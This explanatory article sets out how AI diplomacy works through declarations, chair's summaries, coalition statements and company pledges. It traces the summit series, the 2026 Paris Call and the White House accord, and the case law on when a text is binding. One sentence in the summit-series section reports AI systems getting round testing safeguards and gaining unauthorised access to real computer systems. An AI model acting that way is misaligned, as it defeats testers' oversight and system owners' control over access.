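# Consensus declarations, chair's summaries and voluntary pledges in AI diplomacy

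## The documents and the meetings that produce them

Most international agreements about artificial intelligence are non-binding instruments, which no court can enforce. They create political expectations about what those who agree to them will do, but no duties under international law. Diplomats often prefer the phrase "politically binding", which sounds firmer but means the same thing. Since 2023 governments have discussed AI at a series of dedicated summits, at the United Nations and in smaller groups such as the G7. These meetings have usually produced a declaration, a statement or a summary, and rarely a treaty. AI companies have also made non-binding promises at some of them, chiefly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

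Three such documents appeared within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, 22 presidents, prime ministers and other senior figures asked companies and governments for stronger oversight in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of several American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 9 November, governments and AI companies together signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, the French president's office. No court can enforce any of the three, but they differ enough in other ways that a few terms are needed to distinguish them.

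### The kinds of document

A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend to be binding under international law. Few treaties deal with AI. One is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which was opened for signature in September 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union. States also commonly use treaties to found international organisations. In Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

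A General Assembly resolution is a decision of the UN body in which each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly can create and fund UN meetings and panels, but it can generally only recommend how member states should act. In resolution 79/325, for example, it set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026.

A consensus declaration is a negotiated text that is adopted when no participant objects, or endorsed by all who choose to join. Delegates negotiate drafts without voting, so a single unhappy delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the best-known AI example.

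A few states write a coalition statement and then open it to others who agree, without trying to bring in everyone. One example is the leaders' call of September 2026, which the President of the Republic of Finland still invites leaders of other countries to endorse. The United States used the same form for a very different message in June 2026, when it and 34 other nations signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Tanner and colleagues list that statement among the results of a summit on Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. A coalition statement can end up with more names than a consensus declaration, but the drafters' aim is different. Because they seek only willing signatories, they do not have to write for the most reluctant participant, as they would if they wanted everyone in the room to sign.

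A chair's summary is an account of a meeting that the chair issues on its own authority. The participants have not negotiated it or approved it line by line, so only the chair is formally responsible for the wording. Some chairs call it a "chair's statement". The British government issued a chair's summary at the end of the Bletchley summit, alongside the declaration.

A voluntary pledge is a promise that a state or company makes about its own conduct without a legal duty to make it. In AI, the important pledges come from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 firms made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which later texts, including the Paris Call, have cited as groundwork.

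Titles are a poor guide to what kind of document a text is. The White House accord, despite its treaty-like name, is a set of company pledges that a president also signed. The Paris text of November 2026 has three names. It is a "call" on the French president's site, a "joint declaration" in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and a "declaration" in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It combines promises by governments, by developers and by both together.

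### Three questions to ask of any text

It helps more to ask how binding the text is, who signs it, and who follows up.

How binding a text is depends first on its legal status, which the people who make it sometimes want to blur. Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson, speaking to the same reporters, accurately described its commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Wording also matters. In the Paris text, developers "commit" to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, but signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting of serious incidents. Neither clause is law, but a critic could hold a company to the shutdown clause much more easily than to the one on incidents.

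A treaty has a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the authentic text and the official list of parties. Non-binding texts often have nobody in that role, so published copies can differ. The Prime Minister of Canada listed six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups as signatories of the Paris text, and noted that the list was still open. A day later Government.nl listed nine governments and nine companies: Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had been added, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was missing. Anyone who quotes a number of signatories should therefore give its date. The Canadian copy also lacks the word "verification", which the French and Dutch copies include among the areas that need urgent results.

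The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, as Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had signed in Washington six weeks before. The form of an endorsement can also be diplomatically significant. Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, endorsed the principles of Pax Silica through a separate joint statement and did not join the list of 24 signatories.

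Follow-up means the deadlines, reports, reviews and outside tracking that show whether signatories kept a commitment. Some texts schedule follow-up. The UN's Global Dialogue, for example, will meet again in New York in May 2027, after a 40-member scientific panel gives it an annual report. The leaders' call of September 2026 sets no deadline and no date for another meeting.

A text can do well on one of these questions and badly on another because each kind of strength makes different demands on different people. A government that wants to join a treaty often has to get it through parliament, and the treaty then binds later governments too, so it will hold out for softer duties or stay away. A long list of signatories makes a text less precise, since every extra party whose agreement the drafters need can object to a phrase. Follow-up requires money and staff, and somebody has to agree to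 let others look at their record. Negotiators who cannot meet all these demands settle for a text that is strong in only some of these ways.

The Global Dialogue is one such bargain. Every UN member has a seat and the next session has a date, but taking part doesn't oblige any state to do anything about its own AI industry. Tanner and colleagues add that the Assembly has so far provided for only one more session. The White House accord is nearly the reverse. It has few signatories, but they control much of the American industry, and the steps are fairly concrete. Each company is to have an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. At its launch, the accord had no clear means of enforcement, though Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement.

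Follow-up can also continue with little political support. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process includes a reporting framework under which AI developers describe how they manage risk. Officials updated the framework in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations, but they did not mention the process in any of their texts.

### The summit series

The meetings usually called "the AI summits" are a series that began at Bletchley Park in England. The series has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. A government offers to host, then chooses the event's name, the guest list and the documents it will seek. This largely explains why the documents differ so much.

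| Summit | Host | Documents issued | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| | | Chair's summary | None; the British chair issued it |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with a statement of intent on safety science | Ten countries and the EU |
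| | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| | | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, but not the United States or the United Kingdom |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations at the first count |
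| | | Voluntary commitments on frontier AI | Indian and foreign AI companies |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet | None yet |

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted a small meeting solely about the dangers of frontier AI. These were that people would use it to build weapons or attack computer networks, or that developers would lose control of it. He invited China, against the advice of some in his own party, because he thought an agreement on such risks would be worth little without China. He also wanted to make Britain the natural home of work on AI safety, and his government set up an AI Safety Institute at the same time.

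South Korea hosted the next summit half a year later, with Britain as co-host, and widened the agenda. Safety became one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusion, and the full title of the Seoul Declaration includes all three. The hosts also split the event by rank, with leaders of a small group adopting the declaration and ministers from a larger group adopting a separate statement. This is why Seoul produced two government texts with such different lists of supporters.

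By February 2025, when the summit met in Paris, its name no longer included the word "safety". President Emmanuel Macron wanted to show that Europe, and especially France, was a place to build AI. He announced €109 billion of investment at the summit, and his organisers divided the programme among work, culture, public-interest AI, trust and global governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

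India, the first host from the developing world, chose "impact". Its organisers built the programme around people, planet and progress, and were mostly concerned with who gets to use AI: access to computing power, models that work in local languages, and uses in farming and medicine. The shift from safety to action to impact was due partly to fashion and partly to the change of government in Washington. The guest list probably mattered too. The UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and machines to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Those consultations were for a different forum, but they suggest why a host that wants 80 or 90 governments to endorse its declaration would not lead with the dangers of frontier models.

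Safety has since come back in two documents produced outside the summit series. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Macron, whose own summit had been about action, put "safety and security" into the title of the text he hosted in November.

There are also far more meetings outside the series than there were in 2023. In about six weeks of the summer of 2026, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies at Évian, the Pax Silica partners met in Washington, the Global Dialogue and two other UN gatherings on technology took place in Geneva, and China held its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Most of these meetings produced a text. A government that dislikes the draft at one meeting can now wait for the next or write its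 own text.

Switzerland will hold its summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month after the Global Dialogue's session in New York and sixteen months after the New Delhi summit, the longest gap in the series so far. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti gave some idea of his government's preferences at the first Global Dialogue. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that call and his argument that AI governance must put people at the centre.

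## What makes a text binding, and what a non-binding text can still do

A text binds states under international law if they intended it to. Its title, format and even signatures are only evidence of that intention. Courts have therefore found that the minutes of a meeting created binding duties, and that a "Convention" the United Nations had published in its treaty series did not.

### The legal test

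The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers how states make, interpret and end treaties, defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whether it consists of one document or several, and "whatever its particular designation". Promises made by companies are therefore not a treaty, however solemn they sound. The Convention does not cover unwritten agreements, and a deal governed by one country's domestic law, such as an embassy's lease of a building, is an ordinary contract. Written agreements between governments usually meet these conditions, so the harder question is whether the governments meant to create legal rights and duties or only political expectations.

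The UN's court for disputes between states, the International Court of Justice (1978), considered whether a joint communiqué could be binding in a case about the Aegean seabed. The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and issued a communiqué to the press, which neither of them signed or initialled. In it they "decided" that the court should resolve their dispute over the continental shelf. Greece later sued on its own and relied on the communiqué as proof of Turkey's consent. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué is not an agreement under international law.

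The judges rejected Turkey's point about form. They knew of no rule that prevents a communiqué from being an international agreement, so they looked at its terms and the circumstances in which the two leaders wrote it. They sided with Turkey on both. Before the meeting, Turkey had offered only to go to court jointly, once the two governments had negotiated a special agreement defining the issues. The communiqué also brought forward a meeting of experts on the shelf, which was hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise to let either side sue. Even Greece's later diplomatic notes described a special agreement as necessary. The court held only that the prime ministers had made no immediate commitment to let one side sue alone, and it left open whether the communiqué had other legal implications.

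In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the same court held by 15 votes to 1 that minutes were binding. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed them at Doha in December 1990. Saudi Arabia would continue mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could take their dispute over islands and sea boundaries to the court. When Qatar did so, Bahrain's foreign minister stated that he had thought he was signing a political understanding, and that his country's constitution would not have let him do more. The judges said they did not need to consider his intentions. He had signed a text recording commitments that his government accepted, and he could not later claim it was only a political understanding. The minutes listed what each side had consented to, rather than merely summarising a discussion.

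A record of "outcomes" that ministers sign may be binding despite its heading. A chair's summary is less likely to be binding, because the participants have not approved its wording.

By contrast, in *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands* (2025), a dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, the court concluded that a document called a "Convention" was not a treaty. Gabon relied on the document, which it said the two countries' presidents had signed at Bata in 1974. It had articles and a preamble about "definitively" fixing the frontier, and Gabon had registered it with the UN in 2004. But some of its undertakings appeared to depend on further agreements, which the two governments never made. The governments also negotiated between 1979 and 2003 over matters the document had supposedly settled, and neither side mentioned it.

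These two rulings weighed wording and behaviour somewhat differently. In 1994 the judges relied on clear wording despite the minister's account and Qatar's delay in registering the minutes. The 2025 ruling gave decades of behaviour more weight than wording that looked like a treaty's, but that wording was less clear than in 1994 and the judges had no record of how the text was drafted.

In a recent arbitration, £100 million depended on such a reading. In 2024 the United Kingdom still owed Rwanda two payments of £50 million under a binding finance agreement linked to their treaty on asylum seekers. After a change of government in London, British diplomats sent a note asking Rwanda to "forgo" the money, with an annex under which the finance agreement would be "accordingly amended". Rwanda replied the next day that the arrangements were "acceptable". Three months later it withdrew this reply,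 and it then began the arbitration.

In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Rwanda v UK Award* (2026), the tribunal found that the two notes alone did not unambiguously establish an agreement. The majority then examined earlier drafts, emails between officials, and Rwanda's internal record of a telephone call between ministers. According to that record, the note would be "legally binding for both parties" once Rwanda had approved it. British officials had labelled a draft of the covering note "political", but the majority still found Rwanda bound by its reply. One of the three arbitrators dissented.

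### Work at the International Law Commission

The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 1947 to develop and codify international law. It has been working on non-binding texts since 2023 and has so far done little more than restate the test for whether a text is binding. In June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee presented five draft conclusions (Fife, 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements*). The Commission then provisionally adopted them, according to Santalova, who assisted the Russian member (*The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*).

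Under the draft conclusions, whether an agreement is binding depends on whether those who made it intended it to be. Readers should assess each text separately and weigh the evidence as a whole. Many drafters now include a sentence stating that the text is not legally binding, and under the conclusions such a sentence is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. The first proposal had "sufficient" without "normally", but members worried that other clauses might contradict the disclaimer, for example by sending disputes to a tribunal. Santalova mentions two codes of conduct against piracy that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each. The absence of a disclaimer does not show that a text is binding.

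The Commission expects to take up a list of indicators of intention in 2027, and the more controversial question of what legal consequences a non-binding text can have. Its drafts cover agreements made by governments, ministries and cities, but its members deliberately left out private bodies. The work therefore does not cover company pledges or the promises that AI developers made alongside governments in the Paris Call.

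### Verbs, final clauses and registration

Drafters who want their intentions to be clear to a court follow certain wording conventions. In a treaty, the "Parties" typically "shall" do something, or they "agree" or "undertake" to do it. In a non-binding text, "participants" or "signatories" usually "will", "intend to" or "should" do it. The Commission followed these conventions in its own drafts, choosing "participants" over "parties" because lawyers associate "parties" with treaties.

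How much a government promises in a declaration also depends on the verb. A government that "resolves" or "commits" to do something announces a decision about its own conduct. "Should" is weaker because it only expresses a recommendation, often for somebody else to carry out. A government that "recognises" or "welcomes" something states an opinion without promising anything.

A text's verbs do not settle on their own whether it is binding. Greece argued that "décidé" and "doivent être résolus", in the French original of the Brussels communiqué, were words of decision and obligation, but it lost. Under the British note to Rwanda, the exchange would "place on record the understanding" of the two governments and "come into effect" on the date of the reply. British drafters normally use phrases like these for non-binding arrangements and write "enter into force" in treaties, but the majority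 of the tribunal still found that the exchange was a binding amendment.

The end of a document is often a better guide to whether it is binding than its verbs are. Treaties usually end with final clauses, which set out how states sign and ratify, how many ratifications bring the treaty into force, how a party can withdraw and who keeps the original. The Bletchley Declaration has no such clauses and ends with governments looking forward to meeting again in 2024.

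Registration with the UN Secretariat is another sign that a text is binding. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties, and a party cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. A government that registers a text is therefore claiming that it is binding, though that claim can fail, as it did with the Bata document. The Doha minutes show that late registration does not make a treaty less binding. Some drafters rule out registration in advance, as the states that signed the Helsinki Final Act did in 1975.

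### Measuring how hard a commitment is

A court has to decide whether a text is binding or not, but political scientists have found it more useful to measure commitments by degree. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues proposed three measures. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to apply the rule and settle disputes about it. Delegation is low in a forum where members only talk, moderate in a body that gathers information and monitors, and high in a court.

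The table applies these measures to one sentence from each of three AI texts. It includes the EU's AI Act, which is a law rather than an international pledge, to show the top of the scale.

| Source of the sentence | What it contains | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments "resolve to support" an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Low | Low | Low |
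| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | Companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds | Low | Moderate | Low |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, 2024 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities "without undue delay" | High | Moderate to high | High |

The Bletchley sentence scores low on every criterion. A government could "support" a research network with a large grant or with a friendly speech, and the sentence sets no deadline and names no outside judge to decide whether either is enough.

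The Seoul sentence has no more legal force, since the companies themselves called their commitments voluntary, but it is much more definite. A company breaks its commitment if it releases a model whose risks exceed the threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds and largely decides for itself whether a model has crossed them, so it could keep the commitment by choosing a threshold that no model is likely to reach. The sentence therefore scores only moderately for precision. It scores low for delegation because no outsider has authority to rule on a breach.

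The AI Act legally requires providers to report serious incidents, which it defines, to bodies including the European Commission's AI Office. Reports are due "without undue delay", which leaves some room for argument, though a voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines in days. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's courts.

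A "non-binding" text scores low on obligation, but its other two scores can vary widely. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for independent auditors, so it has more delegation than the Seoul sentence, even though its signatories had no legal duty to accept the auditors. Binding texts vary just as much. In their asylum treaty, Rwanda and the United Kingdom took on a binding duty to make arrangements for resettling "a portion" of Rwanda's most vulnerable refugees in Britain, without saying how many or by when. According to Aceris Law's *Rwanda v. UK* (2026), the tribunal read this as a duty on both sides to negotiate in good faith. It unanimously rejected Rwanda's claim because the evidence did not show that Rwanda had ever made a concrete proposal. A precise pledge may well be more useful than such a vague duty to a government that wants a particular thing done.

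### Why governments choose non-binding texts

In the classic account, *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson argued that governments use informal agreements to move quickly, avoid ratification, keep their promises out of public view and stay free to renegotiate. Avoiding ratification saves time. Negotiators spent about two years on the Council of Europe's AI convention, and countries then had to ratify it one by one. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but can endorse a declaration at the summit itself.

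In some fields, states choose non-binding commitments because they can be kept secret. President Kennedy's promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey helped to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and he could not have put it in a public treaty. Secrecy explains very little about the use of non-binding texts at AI summits, because the hosts want wide publicity.

Uncertainty is probably the strongest reason to choose a non-binding text for AI. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that softer arrangements are easier to reach, let governments keep more of their independence, and let them learn about a problem before they fix the rules. A treaty clause written in 2023 about that year's most capable models would have needed amending almost at once, and amendments normally need fresh consent from the parties. Governments can replace a summit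 declaration at the next summit.

Companies can also sign a non-binding text. They build frontier AI, but they cannot be parties to a treaty between states, so a treaty could not have included the developers' promises in the Paris Call.

Critics answer that the same features make these texts easy to sign and easy to leave. If signing has no consequences, other governments learn little from it about what the signatory will do. A government can also promise only what it was going to do anyway, in which case it complies perfectly but the text does not change its conduct. Lipson accepted part of this objection. He argued that states use treaties to stake their reputations on a promise, and that they stake less when they choose an informal text.

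The partnership between Britain and Rwanda illustrates how a treaty can make an agreement harder to leave. It began in 2022 as a non-binding memorandum, which the two governments replaced with a treaty in December 2023, after the British Supreme Court had ruled the removal policy unlawful. When a new British government dropped the scheme, it had to seek Rwanda's consent to cancel £100 million of payments, give three months' notice to end the treaty, and defend itself before an international tribunal. Under the memorandum, it could have left without owing Rwanda anything under international law. Yet the treaty did not save the policy, which had been politically dead for more than a year when the notice went out.

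Kal Raustiala, a law professor, offered a more general reply to the critics in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005). He separated an agreement's legal form from its depth (how far states must change what they do) and from its arrangements for monitoring and enforcement. Governments trade these off against one another, for example by accepting a binding form only if the duties are less demanding or the checks are weaker. On this view, the Seoul commitments should be compared with the treaty that the same governments would actually have ratified, which might have required less, and not with an equally ambitious treaty that has inspectors, because no such treaty was on offer. The argument shows that a non-binding text can be deep and well monitored, but it gives no reason to think that any particular AI declaration is either.

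### What a non-binding text can still do

Non-binding texts can have legal consequences without creating duties of their own. In *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, which opened the Commission's project, Forteau (2024) warned against assuming that international law has no bearing on such texts.

Interpretation is the least controversial example. When lawyers disagree about what a treaty means, they may look at how its parties have applied it since, and, as Fife noted, an agreement need not be binding to count as evidence of such practice. Suppose every party to the Council of Europe's AI convention endorsed a non-binding declaration on how to assess the risks of an AI system under that convention. A tribunal could then use the declaration to work out what the convention's vaguer duties require. Non-binding texts may also contribute to customary international law,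 the unwritten rules that develop from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Some serve as a step towards a treaty. A text with no force under international law can also have effects in a country's domestic law, which is one way companies might face liability for broken pledges.

Good faith is more disputed. Governments expect one another to make a serious attempt at what they have endorsed, but the consequence of ignoring this is political, in that diplomats who do so have more trouble getting their next promise believed. A few lawyers would go further and apply estoppel, a rule that stops a state from going back on a clear statement on which another state has relied to its detriment. Santalova reports that members of the Commission were cautious about both ideas. Their caution is understandable, because governments would sign fewer declarations or write emptier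 ones if a disclaimer no longer protected them from legal claims. Estoppel is also hard to establish. Britain pleaded it against Rwanda as a fallback, and Rwanda replied that it requires "clear and consistent acceptance", a standard that most summit texts would fall far short of. The majority found that the two states had amended their agreement and decided the case on that basis.

Non-binding AI texts probably have their most important effect on domestic politics. A government or company that makes a public promise gives its critics a standard to hold it to. Opposition politicians, journalists and employees then need to show only that it broke the promise, not that the promised conduct is desirable. In August 2025, for example, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it had agreed to. This kind of pressure requires critics who are free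 to speak and a promise specific enough to break. A resolution to support a research network would have given the parliamentarians little basis for an accusation.

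## Declarations adopted by consensus

Specific promises rarely remain in a declaration when every government present has to accept the wording. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 shows why. Its endorsers include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the final text is short. A late draft is also public.

### From the host's draft to the last signature

The host government writes a first version, which diplomats call the zero draft, and sends it to the capitals of the countries it has invited. Ministries there mark it up, usually based on what they could defend at home. The host has an advantage at this stage because its topics and headings stay in unless somebody removes them. India organised its summit around seven themes, which it called chakras, and the declaration has a part for each.

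Where delegations disagree, the drafters put the competing wordings in square brackets, as in this invented example: "Participants [commit to] [will consider] sharing reports of serious incidents [, while respecting national laws]." Negotiators can remove a bracket by choosing one wording, finding a vaguer one that covers both, or cutting the sentence. Choosing tends to take longest because a delegation has to give way, which is partly why final texts contain so many phrases like "where appropriate" and "while respecting national laws". Both phrases appear in the New Delhi Declaration.

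Hosts often finalize a text through a silence procedure. The chair circulates a proposed final version with a deadline, perhaps a day or two away, and treats it as agreed unless a delegation objects before then. An official with doubts must persuade superiors to "break silence" and take the blame for the delay. By staying silent, a government can accept a text without expressing support for it.

The text of the New Delhi declaration was settled early. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft that the Council's secretariat sent to officials from the member states on 10 February, nine days before the date in the declaration's preamble. The secretariat called the draft "revised", so some governments had presumably seen an earlier version. It contained no square brackets, which mark wording that is not yet agreed. The only gaps were the number of countries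 and the list of endorsers, which had the letters A, B and C as placeholders.

The final declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is almost identical to the draft, and the leaders and ministers who attended changed none of its promises. Apart from the list of endorsers, the final text only corrects "in complimentarily with" to "in complementarity with" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes "centered" to "centred", adds a comma, and drops the blank for the number of countries.

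Many people had expected the New Delhi Declaration on Friday 20 February, but it appeared late on Saturday, after the summit had closed, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The wording was settled by then, so India was probably still collecting endorsements.

### Why the published counts differ

Officials and journalists have given the number of endorsers as 86, 88, 89 and 91, each of which is right for a particular date or definition. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 21 February that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed. The organisations, which bring the total to 88, were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

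Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian government used that figure in March in its magazine New India Samachar, in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The copy of the declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The latest count of 91 therefore consists of 89 countries and two organisations.

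A late endorser must accept the text as it stands, so the host can advertise more endorsements without making concessions. India's state broadcaster presented the first 88 endorsements as a "broad-based global consensus" (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The number is a weak measure of consensus, partly because it counts the EU and each of its 27 member states separately, and partly because governments readily sign texts that commit them to little.

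### The least willing party

When a decision requires unanimity, the party that wants an agreement least has the most power. In *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a study of the north-east Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal argued that if a measure needs the agreement of every significant party, and each party judges it purely on its merits, the group will do only what its least enthusiastic member accepts. He called this the law of the least ambitious programme.

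A host that does not need a reluctant government's support does not have to write the declaration to suit it. A host can also offer something unrelated, such as money or a trade deal, in return for accepting a stronger text, and the reluctant government then no longer judges the text on its merits.

Whether a host should leave out a reluctant government to get a stronger text depends on how much that government matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five states are negotiating a text whose strength can run from 0 (empty) to 10 (very strict). State A will accept a strength of at most 2, B 5, C 6, D 8 and E 9. State A hosts 70% of the world's frontier AI, and each of the others hosts 7.5%. One rough way to score a text is to multiply its strength by the share of frontier AI that its signatories host. Another is to multiply its strength by the number of signatories, which treats all states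 as equal.

**Toy example: five states, invented numbers**

| Text | Strength | Share of frontier AI | Strength × share | Strength × number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all five | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 10 |
| Coalition of B, C, D and E | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 20 |
| Coalition of C, D and E | 6 | 22.5% | 1.35 | 18 |
| Both: all five accept 2, and B, C, D and E also accept 5 | 2 for A, 5 for the others | 100% | 2.9 | 22 |

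The weak text that everybody signs scores higher than the stronger text signed by the four states without A when the measure is share of frontier AI (2.0 to 1.5), but lower when it is number of states (10 to 20). The two texts would tie by share if A hosted 60% of frontier AI, and the stronger text would score higher if A hosted less. Governments can also sign both texts, which scores higher on both measures than signing either one alone.

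These scores assume that states do what they sign and would not have done it anyway. The second assumption is doubtful for A. If A accepts a strength of 2 because it already behaves that way, its signature has no effect, and the consensus text scores at most 0.6 by share (2 × 30%), well below the coalition's 1.5. The case for including the most powerful and most reluctant state therefore depends on whether signing changes its behavior.

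### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

Underdal's rule implies that a consensus text will be as weak as its most reluctant signatory requires, but not necessarily weak throughout. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Describing the danger committed them to nothing, and neither Washington nor Beijing insisted on softer words about it. The countries were much more careful about what to do. According to the trade magazine Computer Weekly, they would build risk-based policies, including tools for safety testing, but national approaches might differ with circumstances and legal frameworks, which even a government with no particular plans could accept.

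The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, apparently for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. The American government gave no formal explanation. The closest it came was Vance's speech to the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade led by the UN's trade and development body, published a commentary speculating that the Trump administration also disliked the emphasis on the public good and on a stronger UN, and that Britain regretted that safety had been pushed aside.

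The Paris refusals don't fit the toy example, which puts every state on a single line from weak to strong. More text on governance and security might have won over Britain but put off the United States still further. France did not gain a stronger document from the two absences. It had called its text a "statement" rather than a "declaration", which eTrade for all took as a deliberate reduction in ambition. The signatories also only "noted" the earlier voluntary commitments on safety, which is weaker than endorsing or even encouraging them. A host that drafts for a wide group and then loses a reluctant government at the end is still left with the cautious wording it adopted to include that government.

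Both absentees endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The American decision is more informative because the same administration was in office both times and had not become more favourable to international rules. Nolan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech and urged other countries to build on American technology.

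He could reject global governance in the same week that his government endorsed the declaration because the text commits governments to so little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in it. Governments "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI applications, a network of scientific institutions and several other initiatives, but don't commit to joining or funding any of them. At the end they "remain committed" to advancing "shared aspirations". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear, although the series began as the AI Safety Summit. The closest passage is on "secure and trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) accurately reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

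This is consistent with Underdal's rule but does not prove it. India was mostly interested in access to AI, and it might have written a similar text even if it had not sought American agreement. Britain's endorsement is harder to explain by the wording. In Paris, Britain had asked for more on governance and national security, but in New Delhi it accepted a text with no plan for global governance, in which the governments said only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. Either Britain had lowered its standards, or it had reasons in Paris that it did not state.

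During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains. India could in principle have offered to join in exchange for American consent to a stronger declaration, but the wording was settled by 10 February and shows no sign of such a trade.

### What thin texts are good for

Diplomats who defend thin texts usually point to the shared vocabulary they create. Once governments have accepted a phrase, it becomes "agreed language", which negotiators can copy into the next document without reopening the argument. At Bletchley, governments that had never discussed the subject together accepted the term "frontier AI". Companies then used it in their Seoul commitments, and the leaders who signed the call of September 2026 put it in the call's title. A common term makes it easier for officials in Seoul and Ottawa to tell whether they are regulating the same thing.

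But governments can drop agreed language as easily as they reuse it. The drafters in New Delhi left out the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm. The phrases that last are likely to be those that nobody powerful objects to.

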